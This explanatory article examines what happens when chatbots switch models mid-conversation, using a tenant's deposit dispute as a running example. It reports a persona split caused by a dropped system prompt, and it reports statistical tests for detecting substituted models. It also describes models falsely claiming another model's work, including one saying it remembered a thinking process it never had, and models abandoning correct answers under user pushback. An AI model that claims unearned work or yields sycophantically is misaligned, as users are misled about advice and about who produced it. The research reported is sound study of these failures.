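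Neither experiment involved a handoff, so applying their results to chat products is an inference. A successor builds a new cache when it reads the transcript, so any plan it forms at the turn 2 question is its own. If that plan also leads to "no", the successor has little reason to disown the predecessor's answer. If the successor would have said "it depends", the mismatch might lead it to disagree. Outright denial should still be rarer at turn 5 than in these experiments, because a plausible legal opinion is much less odd than "bread" after an unrelated sentence, and the tenant hasn't asked whether the answer was an accident.

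### Adoption is more common than denial

The available evidence suggests that a new model does not usually disown its predecessor's answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced assistant messages in 198 conversations from two public collections and gave the conversations to 14 models. When asked only to continue, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

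When asked, the models could detect some of the replacements. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the tested models hadn't written the original messages in these collections either, the score measures how well a model spots a message that doesn't belong, not how well it recognises its own work.

Models also claim work they didn't do. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a software bug and passed the tests. When asked whether the messages were its own, it said yes and falsely added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful coding runs than failed ones. If this carries over to advice, a later model may be more likely to claim an answer that turned out well than one the user is complaining about.

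Adopting an earlier answer can also preserve a mistake. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that successor models on CoQA sometimes seemed to treat inherited answers as settled. A user may then see a consistent chat in which the second model repeats the first one's error.

No published study appears to measure how often a chatbot denies its earlier answers after a real product switches models mid-chat. Such a study could take real chats, change the model before the user asks "Why did you tell me that?", and have people classify the replies as defences, corrections, denials or invented reasons. It would also need to run the same chats without a switch to measure how much the switch adds to the denial rate, because a model can deny its own answers too. For now, the evidence only tentatively suggests that denial is uncommon when the later model can see the earlier answer.

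### When the instructions drop out

The clearest measured case of a chatbot treating its own earlier role as someone else's occurred without a change of model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes "Paul", a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5 that stayed running between conversations. In February 2026, after a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. It replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as a third party.

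Fraile Navarro traced this to the software, which included Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history stayed intact, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul.

He reproduced the fault in a controlled experiment. When the description was missing after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed: the model addressed Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that the Discord message was addressed to it, or answered with a code meant for the automatic checks. None of the 20 sessions with the description present at every turn failed. Restoring it for the user's message also prevented the failure in all ten sessions where he tried it.

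Contradicting the model, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Even then, the model often hadn't returned to its role. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose description had stayed in place. He revised the categories for this comparison after the people and models coding the replies disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar gap, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

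The split is probably less likely in an ordinary chat. When a conversation between Paul and a person replaced the automatic check, none of 20 sessions showed it, even without the description. The study also tested only one model, using a persona with a different name from the underlying chatbot. The tenant talks to ChatGPT or Claude under its usual name, so a revised system prompt is more likely to change how firmly it advises her than to make it speak of itself as someone else. The risk is greater for custom chatbots with invented names and for automatic tasks.

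### Who "I" refers to

If a later model says "I told you that because repainting is the landlord's expense", whether it really gave that advice depends on what "I" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that a conversation with two models should count as having two successive minds, if such systems have minds at all. The new model receives the words but none of the internal states behind them. In their example, one model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", but another takes over partway through and ends it with "habit". On this view, the later model is wrong to say that it gave the earlier advice.

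In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers identifies the speaker with a virtual entity bound to the conversation's thread of memory. One thread can pass through several models, so on this view a later model can truthfully say "I told you that" about an earlier model's answer. A company that presents its chatbot as a single product encourages a similar reading. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both accounts. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the answers too weakly to create a lasting speaker, and he calls the impression of one an illusion.

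For the tenant, the product view is the better guide to responsibility, because the company gave her the advice under one name and can't disclaim it by changing models. But the later model still can't access the earlier model's reasons. The chatbot could therefore tell her that the earlier answer in this chat was no, that it can't recover the reasoning behind that answer, and that it has now checked the advice against her lease.

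## How to tell a model change from other causes of contradiction

At turn 2 the chatbot told the tenant that her landlord isn't allowed to charge her for repainting. Suppose it tells her at turn 6 that he probably is. A different model could have written the second answer, but a single model contradicts itself often enough that the contradiction alone is weak evidence of a model change.

### Contradictions from an unchanged model

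Because the software draws each token at random, one model can give opposite answers to the same question. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true. In mid-2025, running on GPT-5 mini, it gave the same verdict all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses and mixed verdicts for the other 13.2%.

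Someone who asks only twice will notice fewer contradictions. If *k* of the ten verdicts are "true", the share of pairs that disagree is *k*(10 − *k*)/45, which is 20% when one verdict differs and 56% when the verdicts split evenly. So between 2.6% and 7.3% of pairs disagreed across all the hypotheses.

Newer models may answer more consistently. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic measure of whether ten answers to the same question supported one another, and found GPT 5.5 consistent on 97.0% of 270 security questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The bar was fairly low, since the answers only had to support each other more than they conflicted. According to one Claude answer, HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, but according to another it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored highly for quality.

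Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero, so that it should always pick the most probable one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put one-word questions to 165 models at that setting, three times each. Even with the same provider, the answers varied for about one in ten combinations of model and question. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites similar results for hosted services that people expect to be deterministic.

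Within a single chat, random reversals should be rarer, because the model reads its earlier answer before writing the next one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories and then planted a verdict that the model seldom gave. When asked again, the models returned to their usual verdict only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted one, and about 40% as often if the planted answer included reasons.

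An objection from the user can undo this. Huang and Zhang replayed each question and answer with and without one scripted line of pushback, and counted how many more verdicts changed with it. The table gives the increase in percentage points for four of their eleven models.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
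| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5's answers didn't shift under either. So "My friend is fairly sure he can charge me" and "Are you sure?" may have very different effects, and which is more likely to reverse the advice depends on the model. The effects were also 37 to 40 points larger on stories where the model's first answers had been divided than where they had all agreed. A deposit dispute with an ambiguous lease clause could easily be such a borderline case.

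These stories have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic problems, which have known answers, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new working.

A single model can also change its answer over a long conversation. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. They offered each model two possible answers, then suggested the remaining options one turn at a time, asking each time whether it would stick or switch. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models' accuracy averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once. They chose the right answer at the start and kept it through the last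 suggestion only 41.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost less than one percentage point. Even if each suggestion had just a 5% chance of dislodging a correct answer, the answer would survive ten suggestions only about 60% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers for good reasons. They removed the correct option from each question, so that the right response was "none of the above". After the model chose that response, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave up their first answer after 47% to 53% of the correct suggestions and 47% to 49% of the wrong ones. A user therefore learns almost nothing about which answer is better when such a model changes its answer.

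GPT-5.2 did far better on the licensing questions, accepting 93.1% of the right suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones, but it accepted 20.1% of the wrong suggestions on a set of difficult real cases. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and none was newer than GPT-5.2, so current chatbots may do better.

### What a contradiction is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a switch, *S*, after the user has seen a contradiction, *C*. As an illustration, suppose 20% of chats include a switch, and that contradictions appear in 15% of chats with a switch and 10% of chats without one. Then

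$$P(S\mid C)=\frac{0.15\times0.20}{0.15\times0.20+0.10\times0.80}\approx 27\%$$

Of 1,000 such chats, 200 have a switch, and 30 of those contain a contradiction. Of the 800 without a switch, 80 contain a contradiction. So 30 of the 110 contradictory chats had a switch, which means that finding a contradiction raises the estimated chance of a switch only from 20% to 27%. A chat with no contradiction still has a 19% chance of containing a switch.

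Even 27% overstates how often the switch causes the contradiction. If a switch adds to the contradictions that would have happened anyway, 20 of the 30 would have occurred without it, so the switch causes about 10 of the 110, or 9%.

How likely an update was to begin with matters much more than the contradiction. By the earlier estimate from OpenAI's announcements, a ChatGPT user on the newest fast option in 2026 had about a 3% chance of an update during a one-day pause and a 64% chance during a 30-day pause. With the same contradiction rates, seeing a contradiction raises those chances to about 4% and 73%.

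Kinds of evidence are easier to compare using odds. The odds of a switch after seeing the evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is with a switch as without one. For the contradiction, the ratio is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. Raising the probability of a switch from 20% to 90% would take a ratio of 36.

### From labels to changes of style

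A label or notice on the reply comes closest to that, because the company's software adds it and has a record of which model it called. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, safety fallbacks work the same way on the web, in the mobile and desktop apps and in Claude Code, so a missing notice makes a safety fallback unlikely in any of them. It doesn't rule out a new system prompt or a server fault.

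Release notes and status pages are the next best evidence. An update can explain a contradiction only if it took effect between the two answers, and a temporary fault only if it overlapped with one of them. Rollouts can take days, and OpenAI has disclosed some changes weeks late, so the dates often match only roughly. The type of change should also fit the contradiction, since an update that makes replies shorter is a poor explanation for a reversed legal conclusion.

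The data behind the app can be more specific, because it may include a field that names the model for each reply. But companies don't write these fields for users and may rename them or change their meaning without notice. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), a user called Lex examined this data for 48 ChatGPT exchanges. In some of them, a field called "model_slug" contained "gpt-5-chat-safety" instead of the model Lex had selected. Another field indicated that an "autoswitcher" had made the choice.

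Lex published the analysis on September 28, 2025, the day Nick Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing safety routing. The field names are decent evidence that different models answered different messages. There is much weaker evidence for Lex's explanation that any emotional message, or any message addressed to the chatbot's persona, triggered the switch. That explanation rests mainly on two requests to condense a reply. The plain one stayed on GPT-5, while one that began "That's amazing, Nexus" (Lex's name for the chatbot) went to the safety model. The requests differed in praise, use of a name and other wording, and they came at different points in the conversation, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

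All 48 exchanges came from one user, and Lex had another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, parse the data. Lex also inferred OpenAI's motives from the pattern and called the evidence "irrefutable", which a sample like this can't justify. A user can still check the same field to see which model wrote a particular reply, without accepting Lex's conclusions. But the field is doubtful if the reply came through a reseller, because the reseller can forge the data it returns, as *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) points out.

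A model's statement about its own identity is even weaker evidence. A model cannot directly observe which weights are running, so its answer comes from the system prompt or its training data, and either can be wrong. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a system prompt like one a reseller might use, every substitute claimed to be the model it had replaced.

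Turley promised, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The answer doesn't show which model wrote an earlier reply, and it is accurate only if OpenAI's software gives the model the right name. In a product that routes each message separately, asking may also change the model. In Lex's data, one message that was routed to the safety model asked how the "language model" and its persona differed. If questions about the chatbot's identity did trigger the switch, a user who asked which model she was talking to might have been correctly given the safety model's name, even though a different model had written the previous reply.

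Changes of style are the last evidence to consider, because a chatbot's tone can change without a switch and a real switch may be hard to notice. Tian trained programs to recognise models by their writing, then had one model write the first four turns and another take over at turn 5. The table gives the share of turn 5 replies that the best program recognised as not coming from the first model. The program was set to wrongly flag 5% of the first model's own replies, but it flagged 6% to 10%.

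| First model | Replacement | In the replacement's own chat | After the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

Detection fell because the second model imitated the style of the earlier conversation. When Tian had the earlier replies rewritten in a third model's style, the second model's continuation moved towards that style instead. The imitation was still measurable six turns after the switch. Its strength varied, and detection fell only slightly when Luna replaced Sol. But if a trained program misses nearly half the switches from Sonnet to Haiku, a reader who notices nothing can't conclude that the model stayed the same.

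### Statistical tests of model identity

Researchers can detect a model change more reliably by comparing many outputs than by judging one. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. The test can flag a service that is running the model it claims to run (a false positive), or it can miss a substitution. Its power is the share of real substitutions it catches.

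An influential early version is Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. In their simulations, a model continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia about ten times each, which gave 250 continuations per source. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If *k̄* is the average count, the distance between sources *A* and *B* is

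$$D=\bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\bar k_{AB}$$

The first two terms compare continuations from the same source, and the third compares continuations from different sources. If one model produced both sets, continuations match across the sources about as often as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the two sets together, divide them at random and recalculate *D*, repeating this many times. An observed *D* above 95% of the shuffled values counts as a difference, which sets the false-positive rate at 5%.

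At this sample size, the test had a median power of 77.4% against subtle changes, such as running the model at lower numerical precision. It detected every complete replacement except some between Llama models, where power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

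Bruckner's test of July 2026 needs only one word per answer and relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, while Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages and compared how often each answer came up. With all 40 combinations, about 600 answers, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which is the rate of each of the two kinds of error when the threshold is set to make them equally common. With 120 answers, the rate was 10.6%. The method does not cover models that always reason before answering, and a model's pattern can drift after an update.

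*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies models from their answers to selected questions. These resellers don't document where their access comes from, so the result doesn't carry over to the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the tests on services whose real model they knew. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of cases without a substitution and missed 18.67% of substitutions. A positive result is therefore about 17 times as likely when the model has been substituted as when it hasn't. It would raise a 20% suspicion of substitution to about 81%, while a contradiction would raise it to 27%.

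A positive test result doesn't necessarily mean the model is different. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that an honest provider may use its own temperature, word-choice limits or system prompt, and that a test with only one reference setup can wrongly flag these differences as a substitution. Published error rates may not cover that case. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests services with five multiple-choice prompts, counts a false positive only when the honest service has the same settings as the reference.

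Occasional switching, which would happen in many routed chats, is harder to detect than complete replacement. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also makes this point. If a share ρ of answers comes from another model, the expected distance in Gao and colleagues' test shrinks to ρ² times its full value. Replacing one answer in ten therefore produces a hundredth of the expected distance that replacing every answer would.

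### Why one chat is rarely enough

These tests use 120 or 250 answers, but an ordinary chat contains only one reply to each message. Repeating the question in the same chat doesn't help much, because each answer joins the transcript and influences the next. A router may also send a request for a random number to the fast model even when a reasoning model wrote the disputed advice. If the model that wrote the advice has since been retired, the user can't collect any more of its answers.

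Comparing answers from a long chat with answers from new ones causes false alarms about model changes. Tian asked Gemma 3 27B for a random digit and got 3 in 94% of new conversations, but 7 in 77% of long ones. Tests based on such questions, with thresholds set in new conversations, wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a different model in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them. Model Equality Testing, also using answers from new conversations as its reference, wrongly reported a change at least 55% of the time for each of the nine models Tian tried.

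In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the tester takes each suspect reply and sends the full conversation before it to the official model four times. The tester then ranks all five replies by how closely they resemble the official model's writing. If the service is using the official model, each rank is equally likely, so the suspect reply comes last one time in five. One last place proves little, but four in a row would happen only (1/5)⁴ of the time, or 0.16%.

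With four turns and 16 reference replies, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations without one. With one turn, it detected about 25% of substitutions. In tests on open models, it detected about 35% after eight turns when each later reply had a one-in-four chance of coming from the substitute.

Most chat users couldn't run LINEUP, even at Tian's price of about $0.45 for four turns, because it needs official access with the same settings. App users usually can't see the system prompt or the saved information that went into each reply. The reference replies must also be fresh. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

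### What a user can check

Without a formal test, the tenant can still narrow down the cause in a few minutes.

1. **Check the label.** She should look for a notice or a model name on both replies, and check whether the model menu still has the model she chose. Two different names establish a switch, though not that it caused the contradiction.
2. **Scroll to the earlier turn.** The first answer may have been less definite than she remembers, or may have depended on a fact she later corrected. She should also read her own messages in between. If the advice changed just after she mentioned her friend's opinion, the model may simply have given way.
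3. **Quote it back.** In a long chat, the early turns may no longer fit in the context window, so she should paste in both answers and the lease clause and ask which answer the clause supports and why. Neutral wording matters, because saying which answer she prefers could push the model towards it. The reply can help her judge the advice, but its account of why the first answer was different may be invented.
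4. **Retry in a new chat with a fixed model.** She should choose a model by name, turn memory off if she can, and ask the original question several times in separate chats, with the lease clause but without her friend's objection. If both answers appear, random variation is enough to explain the contradiction. If only one appears, she can't rule it out: a model that gives the rarer answer one time in ten will show it in only 41% of sets of five tries, and 65% of sets of ten.
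5. **Compare dates.** She should check the provider's release notes for changes between the two answers and its status page for faults at the time of either. If she got the first answer in January 2026 and the second in June, ChatGPT's fast model had certainly changed in between. If both came on the same afternoon, with no notice, no usage limit and no automatic switching on her plan, the likeliest explanation is that one model gave her both answers.
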